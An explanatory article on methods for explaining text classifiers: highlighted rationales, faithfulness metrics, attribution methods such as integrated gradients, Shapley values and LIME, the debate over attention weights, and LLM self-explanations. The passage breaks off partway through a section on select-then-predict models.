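# Sparse word selection and attribution methods for explaining text classifiers

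## What does it mean to highlight the words behind a prediction?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "favourable" or "hostile" for a review. Most classifiers in use now are neural networks with millions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a classifier made a decision. A common remedy is to highlight a few words of the input and present them as the basis for the decision. The hope is that a doctor or a lawyer can then see whether the classifier reached its answer for a good reason.

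An example from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) shows why highlighted words need careful interpretation. A sentiment classifier gave a score of 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 positive, to a review that called a film "a waste of time". The classifier used an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and passes a weighted average to the last layer. It put a high weight on "waste", a highlight most readers would readily accept. Jain and Wallace then kept every other parameter fixed and searched for a very different set of attention weights. They found one that emphasised "was" instead and still produced a score of 0.01.

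"Waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the score. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation*, partly because the search had produced alternative weights separately for each text, which does not show that any one trained classifier would produce such odd weights across a whole dataset. Whoever is right about attention, a highlight is a claim about a classifier that a reader cannot check just by looking at the highlight.

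### Tokens, masks and rationales

A classifier reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Networks built on BERT, a widely used language model, split many words into pieces, so researchers have to put the words back together before showing highlights. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) give each word the highest score among its pieces.

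A mask is a list with one value per token, 1 to keep the token and 0 to remove it. Applied to "what a waste of time", the mask 0 0 1 0 0 keeps only "waste". The kept tokens form the rationale, also known as a highlight, and the share of tokens kept is the selection rate. Keeping only "waste" gives a selection rate of 20% for this phrase and about 2% for the full 51-word review. Some authors use "rationale" more broadly. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes extractive rationales, which consist of fragments of the input, from abstractive ones, which are new sentences that a language model writes to justify the prediction. A mask can produce only extractive rationales.

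A rationale is a local explanation, meaning that it concerns a single prediction. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, contrast this with global interpretability, where a person can follow the whole logic of a model, as with a small decision tree. Even if "waste" explains one negative score, the word may not count against the next film, and the classifier may have no general rule about it.

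There are two ways to obtain a rationale. The first is to take an existing classifier and work out afterwards which tokens mattered, usually with an attribution method, which scores each token's contribution to the prediction. Luo and colleagues note that such post-hoc methods generally don't change the classifier's accuracy. The second is to build the selection into the model. A select-then-predict model has a selector, which produces the mask, and a predictor, which receives only the selected tokens and classifies the text from them.

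In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) regard models of this second design as inherently faithful, provided that the selector and predictor are independent networks, because one knows exactly which words the predictor used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that still has to be verified, by the same tests as post-hoc explanations. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the design shows which words the predictor received but not how the selector, which reads the whole text, chose them.

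### Why a highlight should be short

Without a limit on length, one could highlight the whole text, which always suffices to reproduce the prediction but explains nothing. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) therefore required a rationale to be "short and sufficient", and explicitly assumed that a short selection is interpretable. This assumption is sensible, since Luo and colleagues list the size of an explanation, meaning how much a reader must process, among the factors that affect whether people can understand it.

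Still, a selection can be too short. Shen and colleagues describe a review in which a model selects "life-affirming" and correctly predicts a positive label. The word "not" comes before the phrase, and the reviewer did not mean it as praise, so someone who reads only the selection gets the wrong idea of the review.

The same team tested the assumption on people. They built a model that selects any desired share of a text, took 100 film reviews that it had classified correctly, and showed crowd workers between 10% and 50% of the words, with ellipses replacing the rest. Other workers saw the same amount of randomly chosen text. Both groups guessed the sentiment of the full review. At a selection rate of 10%, workers were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% of the time with random words. At higher rates, workers did better with the model's rationales than with random words,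 and the gains levelled off at around 40% of the text. The study covered one model and one dataset with 110 participants, so the 40% figure may not hold for other models or datasets. Still, the results show that a low selection rate is not in itself evidence of a readable explanation.

### Continuity, semantic coherence and faithfulness

Two rationales of equal length can still differ in how well their words hang together, and here the vocabulary of the field is a trap. Lei and colleagues describe a beer review whose author gave five stars for appearance. The rationale they want is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", an unbroken phrase. To get phrases rather than scattered words, they count how often the mask switches between 0 and 1:

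switches = sum over t of |m(t) − m(t−1)|

where m(t) is the mask value of token t. The masks 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 each keep three tokens, but 0 1 1 1 0 0 switches twice and 1 0 1 0 1 0 switches five times. Fewer switches mean more continuity, the degree to which selected tokens stand next to one another.

Lei and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both call the resulting selections "coherent", but semantic coherence is the degree to which the selected words are related in meaning, whether or not they are adjacent. "Ruby", "amber" and "color", picked from three different sentences, would have strong semantic coherence but no continuity. The sequence "of time maybe i" in the film review is continuous, although its words have little to do with one another.

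Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model used, and it is independent of both. A classifier may well have relied on a comma, a film title and the word "but", in which case an accurate highlight would look incoherent, and highlighting a neat phrase about colour would misrepresent what the model used.

### A convincing highlight can be wrong

Neat highlights are attractive because they are plausible, meaning they match what people consider good reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and they illustrate the problem with a hypothetical system that colours tokens in each text as an explanation. It colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the coloured words convincing and the coloured punctuation suspicious, so they accept the correct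 answers, reject the others and do better at their task. But the system chose those tokens at random, so the classifier may have ignored all of them.

The case is extreme, but it shows that one cannot establish faithfulness by asking people whether a highlight looks right, or even by showing that the highlight helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness anyway, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of it, may be worse off than a judge who gets no explanation.

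They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. Researchers can only hope to measure how faithful an explanation is.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual way to measure it is to change the text and watch the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues define two quantities, both in terms of the probability that the classifier gives to the label it originally predicted:

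sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text without the rationale)

A classifier might label a review positive with probability 0.90. That probability becomes 0.85 when the classifier is given only the highlighted words, and 0.30 when it is given everything except those words. Sufficiency is the first drop, 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is the second, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The highlighted words are therefore nearly enough to reproduce the prediction, and the probability falls sharply when they are removed.

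A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, although "low sufficiency" sounds like a defect. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) instead subtract the fall from 1, so a fall of 0.05 becomes a sufficiency score of 0.95. Anyone who compares figures across papers has to check which convention each paper uses. Under the original definitions, either measure can also be negative, when the classifier becomes more confident after losing words.

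Attribution methods produce graded scores rather than a fixed set of words, so DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the changes. This procedure is called "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea, but with log probabilities and, for short texts, the top one to five tokens, so its values are on a different scale.

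Both measures are still standard. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes them as widely adopted. They have known weaknesses, though, and Carton and colleagues collected some instructive ones by scoring highlights that people had made:

- A Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotators had marked only one. Removing it changed almost nothing, because the other attack was enough for the classifier, and comprehensiveness came out at 0.001.
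- One text had a man who "sits" on a couch and a claim that he is "laying" down. Those two words are all a person needs to see the contradiction. The classifier could not do without the rest, and sufficiency was 0.002 on the scale where 1 is best.
- A harmless comment had no highlighted words at all. The classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so the empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency.

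Carton and colleagues correct for this last problem by comparing each fall with the fall that an empty text would cause. Suppose the classifier in the worked case gave 0.80 to an empty text. Deleting every word would then lower its output by only 0.10, so a rationale with a seemingly small fall of 0.05 has recovered just half of the difference. A handful of disconnected words is also an unnatural input, and the classifier's response may be partly due to this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions refinements meant to avoid this problem by altering the numerical representations of tokens instead of deleting them.

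### Agreement with human highlights

Plausibility is easier to measure, provided that someone has marked the relevant words by hand. Token-level precision is the share of the model's selected tokens that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the annotators' tokens that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the annotators marked ten tokens and the model selected eight, six of which the annotators had also marked, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67.

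There is empirical evidence that a high F1 does not prove faithfulness. Carton and colleagues found that, on five of six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four kinds of model, than for logistic regression or random forests. DeYoung and colleagues found that, on film reviews, attention weights matched human highlights better than the attribution method LIME did, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness.

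### The test data

Much of the research on rationales uses beer reviews. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1,586,259 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's feel, look, smell and taste and give an overall rating. For 1,000 of the reviews they also obtained labels that state which aspect each sentence discusses. Crowd workers were nearly useless for this, agreeing with the researchers' own labels in about 30% of cases. Two people recruited for their knowledge of beer did far better, with a kappa of 0.93 between them. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.)

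Lei and colleagues used this to test rationales. They trained a model on the ratings alone, then checked whether the words it selected for an aspect such as smell fell within the sentences about smell. The ratings are strongly correlated, at 63.5% on average, so a model can predict one aspect from remarks about another. To limit this, they chose subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the aspect ratings were less correlated. They counted any word in the right sentence as correct, even "the", so their precision measure is more lenient than token-level precision.

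ERASER, the collection of DeYoung and colleagues, covers more ground. It brings seven existing datasets with human rationales into one format.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens per document | Share marked as rationale (training data) | Annotator agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment, from trial reports | 4,761 | 1.3% | not reported |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
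| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative sentiment | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question is true | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

The share of text that annotators highlight depends on what they were asked to do. In the film reviews, the original annotators did not have to mark all the evidence, and their highlights cover 7.5% of the validation texts. When DeYoung and colleagues had 50 reviews marked exhaustively, the share was 19.1%. A model can therefore lose precision on the original annotations by selecting a good phrase that nobody marked.

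## How do attribution methods score words, and can the scores be trusted?

Two attribution methods can differ even on whether a word counted for or against the predicted label. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows why.

Suppose that a sentiment classifier responds to only two words. Let g be 1 if the text contains "good" and 0 if it does not, and let n do the same for "not". The output is

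f = 2g − 3gn

and a positive value means a favourable review. "Good" alone gives 2, and "not" alone gives 0, because there is nothing to negate. "Not good" gives 2 − 3 = −1, and an empty text gives 0. How much of the −1 should each word get?

### Deletion and gradients

The most direct method is to delete a word and run the classifier again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define this "leave-one-out" score as

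score of word i = p(full text) − p(text without word i)

where p is the probability of the label that the classifier originally predicted. The same subtraction works on the toy output. Without "good" the output is 0 instead of −1, so "good" scores −1 − 0 = −1. Without "not" it is 2, so "not" scores −1 − 2 = −3.

Scoring words by deleting each one in turn is slow, because a text of 500 words needs 500 extra runs. Feng and colleagues therefore used an approximation called "gradient times input". The gradient is the slope that shows how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products to get the word's score. It scores all the words with a single forward and backward pass through the network. In their experiments, the approximation selected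 the same words for removal as actual deletion did.

In the toy classifier, the slope with respect to g is 2 − 3n, which is −1 when "not" is present. The slope with respect to n is −3g, which is −3 when "good" is present. Both inputs equal 1, so the scores are −1 and −3. These equal the deletion scores because the toy output follows a straight line when only one input changes.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the slope can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, so the input scores zero, even though only that input could have raised the output. The slope can also be close to zero when a classifier is almost certain of its label.

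Deletion's scores for "not good" add up to −4, although the output is only −1. Removing either word eliminates the term −3gn, so deletion includes the full −3 in both words' scores. When words are redundant, the scores add up to too little instead. In the Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, either attack was enough for the classifier. The output can be written as a + b − ab, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding attack is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either attack leaves the output at 1, so deletion gives each a score of 0.

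### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms that any attribution method should satisfy. "Sensitivity" requires that if an input differs from a neutral baseline in only one feature and the two produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this, as the plateau shows. "Implementation invariance" requires a method to give the same scores for two networks that produce the same output for every possible input, even if the networks are built differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the layers, satisfy sensitivity but can violate implementation invariance.

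Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies both. One chooses a baseline x′, moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

score of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. For text, the baseline can be all-zero embeddings.

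For the toy classifier, g and n grow together from 0 to 1 along the path. At fraction α of the path, the slope for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages 0.5, and the slope for "not" is −3α, which averages −1.5. These averages are the words' scores. They add up to −1, the difference between the output for "not good" and the output for the empty text. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

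"Good" now has a positive score. Early in the path, there is little "not" for it to combine with, so adding "good" raises the output. Adding it lowers the output only in the last third of the path.

Completeness holds relative to the baseline, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them the basis of a family of attribution methods called SHAP. Words are added one at a time to an empty text, and a word's score is how much the classifier's output changes when that word is added, averaged over all possible orders.

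"Not good" has two orders. If "good" comes first, it adds 2 and "not" then takes away 3. If "not" comes first, it adds 0 and "good" then takes away 1. "Good" averages (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and "not" averages (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5. In general,

score of word i = sum over S of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where M is the number of words, S runs over every set of the other words, and |S| is the size of that set. The fraction is simply the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

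Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up word scores and a constant, only these scores satisfy three conditions. The scores and the constant must sum to the classifier's output, a missing word must get a score of zero, and a word's score must not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. Deletion fails the first condition on "not good".

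Sundararajan and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem, which shows that integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single path from the baseline and always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The two theorems are compatible because Shapley values average over many paths, so mathematics alone doesn't settle which scores are right. For example, when a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole output of 1, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

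A more practical difference is how much computation the methods need. Even a 20-word sentence has 2^20 subsets, or more than a million, so computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for texts of normal length. The usual approximations sample some of the orders or fit a regression, which is closely related to LIME.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the classifier. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, records the classifier's output for each shortened version, and fits a linear formula to the results. Each word's score is its coefficient in that formula. Versions closer to the full text count for more in the fit, with weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the full text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

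LIME also allows at most K words to have nonzero scores, so that a person can take in the explanation. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the chosen words' coefficients without the penalty. Their version treats a text as a bag of words, so it gives "not" one score however often the word occurs. A highlight therefore marks every "not" even if only one mattered.

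The text in the toy example has only four versions: "not good", "good", "not" and the empty text. If all four have equal weight and K is 2, the best linear formula gives 0.5 to "good" and −1.5 to "not". If the versions with one word missing have half the weight of the full text and the empty version has a quarter, "good" scores 0 and "not" scores −2. If the empty version has zero weight, the scores are −1 and −3, the same as for deletion. The setting of σ, which few readers of a highlight will know about, can therefore change the sign of a word's score.

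| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| LIME, all versions weighted equally | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| LIME, weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼ | 0 | −2 | −2 |

LIME's formula also has a constant, which is 0.75 in the equal-weight case, so its estimate for "not good" is 0.75 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.25, when the true output is −1. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP prevents this error. It uses the same regression but drops the limit on the number of words and gives infinite weight to the full and the empty text, which forces the formula to match the classifier's output on both exactly. With Lundberg and Lee's weights for the remaining versions of the text, the regression yields the Shapley values.

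The scores in the table measure two different things. Deletion measures how the output changes when one word is removed from this particular text, and removing "good" raises the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the total change in output from an empty text to "not good" between the words, and "good" raises the output on average. Neither kind of score is wrong, but a reader who sees "good" in red or green needs to know which kind the colour shows.

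Attribution scores can reveal problems that test accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out texts. But LIME's top words for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" came from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

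### From scores to a highlight

To turn scores into a highlight, one can keep the k words with the highest scores, or slide a window of k words along the text and keep the window with the highest total score. Suppose a method gives the words of "a dull film with awful acting" the scores 0, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2 for the negative label. With k = 2, the top words are "dull" and "awful", with a total of 1.1. The best contiguous span is "awful acting", with a total of 0.8, which leaves out "dull" even though it has the second-highest score.

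Users of these methods must also decide how to handle negative scores. If a highlight shows only words that support the predicted label, deletion highlights both words of "not good" for the negative label, while Shapley values highlight only "not". Ranking words by absolute score avoids this disagreement but hides whether a word counted for or against the label.

Words that score highly individually may not explain a prediction well as a set. Every method in the table gives "not" a larger absolute score than "good", so a one-word highlight would be "not". But given "not" alone, the toy classifier outputs 0, which favors neither class. When words are redundant, the k highest-scoring words can repeat the same evidence.

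### What is left when the unimportant words go

If scores identify the important words, removing the unimportant ones should leave a sensible remainder. Feng and colleagues tried this with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word and recomputes the scores for as long as the prediction stays the same. They also searched over several candidate removals at each step to find the shortest possible remainder.

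The input reduction experiments used three kinds of model. One answered questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one judged whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and one answered questions about images (VQA). Words were removed only from the question or the second sentence, while the paragraph, the first sentence and the image were left intact. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the SQuAD model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

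The remainder was typically this short, averaging 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly classified examples per task and asked crowd workers to do the same tasks, one group with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. With reduced inputs, the workers' F1 on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32. Their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on VQA and from 76% to 28% on SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. When workers saw a reduced input next to a randomly shortened one of the same length, they preferred the reduced one about half the time.

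These words would easily pass a sufficiency test. "Did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, when zero would already be a perfect score. Most of the examples involve paired inputs, where the intact paragraph or first sentence may account for much of the model's confidence, but the team reports similar results for sentiment classification, which uses only one text.

When a necessary word gets a low score, Feng and colleagues mostly blame the model rather than the scoring method. In a question about where the Broncos, a football team, practised for the Super Bowl, the team's name had the lowest score and was removed first. The context named another team that had practised somewhere else, so nobody could answer the question without "Broncos". But the model's confidence barely changed when the word was removed, so the low score correctly reflected how little the model relied on a word it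 needed.

The scores were also fragile. In another question, "advertisement" had the highest deletion score at one step, but the lowest after just the least important word was removed. The word therefore had no stable weight of the kind a heatmap suggests.

### The objection that deleted text is unlike training text

The classifiers in these experiments were trained on complete sentences, not on fragments such as "did". Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally to tests that remove parts of an input, because a drop in the output may mean that the missing part was important, or only that the network had never seen anything like the remainder. They could not find an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the altered data. The objection applies equally to deletion scores, LIME, Shapley values, sufficiency and comprehensiveness,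 since all of them run the classifier on texts with missing words.

Sundararajan and colleagues responded by relying on axioms instead of tests. This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because integrated gradients also evaluates the network on strange inputs. The point halfway between the embedding of "good" and a vector of zeros usually doesn't correspond to any word, yet the network's behaviour there affects the score.

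Another approach is to replace the missing words instead of leaving gaps. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial text as the average over what the missing parts might have been, given the parts that remain. This definition is sensible, but the average is hard to compute, so they suggest treating the features as independent to simplify it. Words in a sentence depend heavily on one another, however, and replacements drawn without regard to the neighbouring words can also produce nonsense.

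One can also change the classifier. Feng and colleagues continued training their models with an extra term that rewarded uncertainty on reduced inputs. The training objective was to maximise

log-probability of the correct label on normal inputs + λ × entropy of the output on reduced inputs

where entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, with 77.4% before and 78.0% after for SQuAD. The average reduced question there grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and "did" became "spend Astor money on ?". Workers who saw the new reduced questions reached an F1 of 52 instead of 32. Training on randomly shortened inputs of the same length did not help.

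This is good evidence that overconfidence on incomplete text caused much of the problem. Retraining is less useful for explaining a classifier already in use, because it produces a different model. Checks that train a new classifier on only the top-scored words have the same limitation.

The strange inputs may also be worth accepting, because the owner of a spam filter should want to know if it gives the same verdict on one meaningless word as on a whole email. That doesn't necessarily make the word the reason for the verdict on the whole email. In a linear classifier it is the reason, because a word contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it, but for a neural network that conclusion needs further evidence.

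### LIME on repeated runs

LIME can also produce different explanations when run twice on the same text. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but later work does not support this as a general claim. *S-LIME* (2021) reports an experiment that used LIME to explain the same prediction 100 times, with 1,000 random samples and five chosen features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. The data were medical measurements rather than text, and a text usually has far more features to choose from than a table.

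*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) and *OptiLIME* (2020) both identify random sampling as a source of the variation. More samples should reduce it, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the scores that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. It finds that these scores are meaningful for linear classifiers and simple decision trees. However, nobody knows in advance how many samples a given text needs. Even with unlimited samples, the scores still depend on σ. In the toy example, the sign of the score for "good" depended on σ even though no sampling took place.

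Small changes to the text can also make explanations unstable. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) describes XAIFooler, a program that searches for small edits that keep a text's meaning but change LIME's ranking of the words. On two measures of how much the explanation changed, these edits had on average 128% and 101% more effect than LIME's inherent instability. The edits are deliberate attacks, so we can infer little from these figures about ordinary rewording. They matter when the person writing the text has a reason to manipulate the explanation, as a user trying to get past a hate-speech filter might.

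*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) still lists stability and fidelity among LIME's open problems, despite numerous attempts to improve the method. Anyone who uses LIME should at least run it several times and treat words that appear in only some of the runs as unexplained.

### Attention weights as scores

There is evidence against using attention weights as word scores, even though they require no computation beyond the prediction itself. One example is the film review in which attention could shift from "waste" to "was". Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradient and deletion scores using Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree (1 means the same order, 0 no relation).

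Most of their models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and carry information along. On the text classification datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. When they replaced the recurrent part with a simple network that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Gradient and deletion scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

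This probably happens because an LSTM mixes information from different words before attention applies its weights. The vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from the rest of the review, so highlighting "waste" credits that word alone with a weight given to the whole vector.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention weights more directly. They set the highest weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. They report detailed figures for recurrent models whose final layer attends to whole sentences. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither deletion changed the class in these models. When only one of the two did, it was usually the deletion of the highest weight. Attention weights therefore contain some information about importance, but the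 item with the highest weight seldom determines the predicted class by itself.

They then removed items in descending order of attention until the predicted class changed, and did the same in an order based on gradients. The better the ranking, the fewer removals this should take. In every model with a component that mixes neighbouring words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such a component, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the explanation above.

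*Attention is not not Explanation* accepts the correlation results but disputes what the alternative weights prove. Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered F1 only from 0.942 to 0.934 for separating hockey from baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 for separating two kinds of news article. They dropped both datasets because attention made so little difference there that shuffling its weights could show hardly anything about explanation.

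Next they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They succeeded on all four remaining datasets, which supports Jain and Wallace's basic claim. But they could not move the weights as far as Jain and Wallace had by altering them for each text separately.

They also checked whether the alternative weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They took a simple network that looks at each word in isolation and forced it to weight the words as the attention model had done. The table gives the F1 scores.

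| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Diabetes and Anemia are classification tasks on hospital discharge summaries. The original attention weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, while the alternative weights seriously hurt its performance on every dataset except Anemia, where they had stayed closer to the originals. Trained attention therefore captures some real information about which words matter for the task. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a word can be useful to a second network without being the reason for the first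 network's prediction.

I think Serrano and Smith's result is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to highlight words, because it compares attention with an alternative that requires one extra pass.

*Order in the Court* (2021) mentions the same doubt from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other importance scores exist. It also lists attempts to repair attention, including sparse versions that give most words a weight of exactly zero. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, both sides of the dispute relied mainly on experiments, and those experiments used small recurrent networks with a single set of attention weights. Current language models have many layers of attention with several sets of weights in each, so there is no obvious set to display.

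### Asking a language model for its important words

When a large language model classifies text in response to a prompt, a user can also ask it which words mattered. The answer, called a self-explanation, is more text generated by the same model and has no guaranteed connection to the computation that produced the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that such answers reflect genuine introspection.

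A common way to test explanations is to insert a word into the text and see whether the label changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the inserted word. This avoids leaving gaps in the text, although an inserted word can also be unnatural. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) explains that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the entire input, because that explanation mentions every influential word even though it is uninformative. Tests in which a model lists or blacks out its important words have the same loophole unless they limit the number of words.

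The proposed remedy is to measure the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether the inserted word changed the label and whether the explanation mentioned it. If the word changes the label in 20 of 100 texts, and a model mentions it in 15 of those 20 and in 10 of the other 80, the correlation is about 0.58. A model that mentions the word every time gets no credit, because its mentions do not distinguish the 20 texts from the 80.

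*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this test into a training signal. The model classifies a text with and without an inserted factor and explains its decision. It receives a reward for mentioning the factor if the factor changed the decision, and for leaving it out otherwise. The worked example uses Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on e-SNLI. The training targets factors that researchers think to insert, which leaves open whether the model's explanations also become more faithful about words already in the text.

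*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) closes the loophole by basing each explanation on a single word from the original text. An attribution method first estimates which word is most influential. The researchers then train the model to give explanations built around that word in three styles: naming it, redacting it from the text, or changing it to create a counterfactual. They call these training targets "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful explanations are not available to train on, and they aim only to improve on the explanations the model gives without this training.

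Even a reliable model would have difficulty with the one-word format on a text like "not good", where the classification depends on both words together. The model also learns to repeat the attribution method's mistakes, because its training targets come from that method.

*From Plausible to Actionable* criticizes both the explanations and the tests used to evaluate them. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Small changes to the input can change the output for reasons unrelated to the word being tested. Asking for an explanation can also lower the model's accuracy, so the explanation may be for a different prediction than the model would have made without the request.

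## How can a classifier be trained to decide from a few words?

Highlighting words after a classifier has made its prediction doesn't show whether the classifier relied on them. The select-then-predict model of Lei and colleagues addresses this by first selecting words, then passing only those words to the part of the model that makes the prediction. Training it requires only texts and their labels, whereas earlier methods also needed people to mark the relevant words in the training texts.

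### From text to prediction

The selector, which Lei and colleagues call the "generator", reads the whole text in both directions with a recurrent network and gives each token a probability of being kept. For "a pleasant amber colour", the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. A random draw for each token then produces the mask. If the draws are independent, a mask's probability is the product of the probabilities of its values. The mask 0110, which keeps "pleasant amber", has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.40. The mask 1010, which keeps "a" and "amber", has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.01.

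The predictor, called the "encoder" in the paper, is another recurrent network. It receives only the kept tokens and, for a beer review, outputs a rating between 0 and 1. But the selector receives the full text, so it could learn to signal the label through its choice of tokens.

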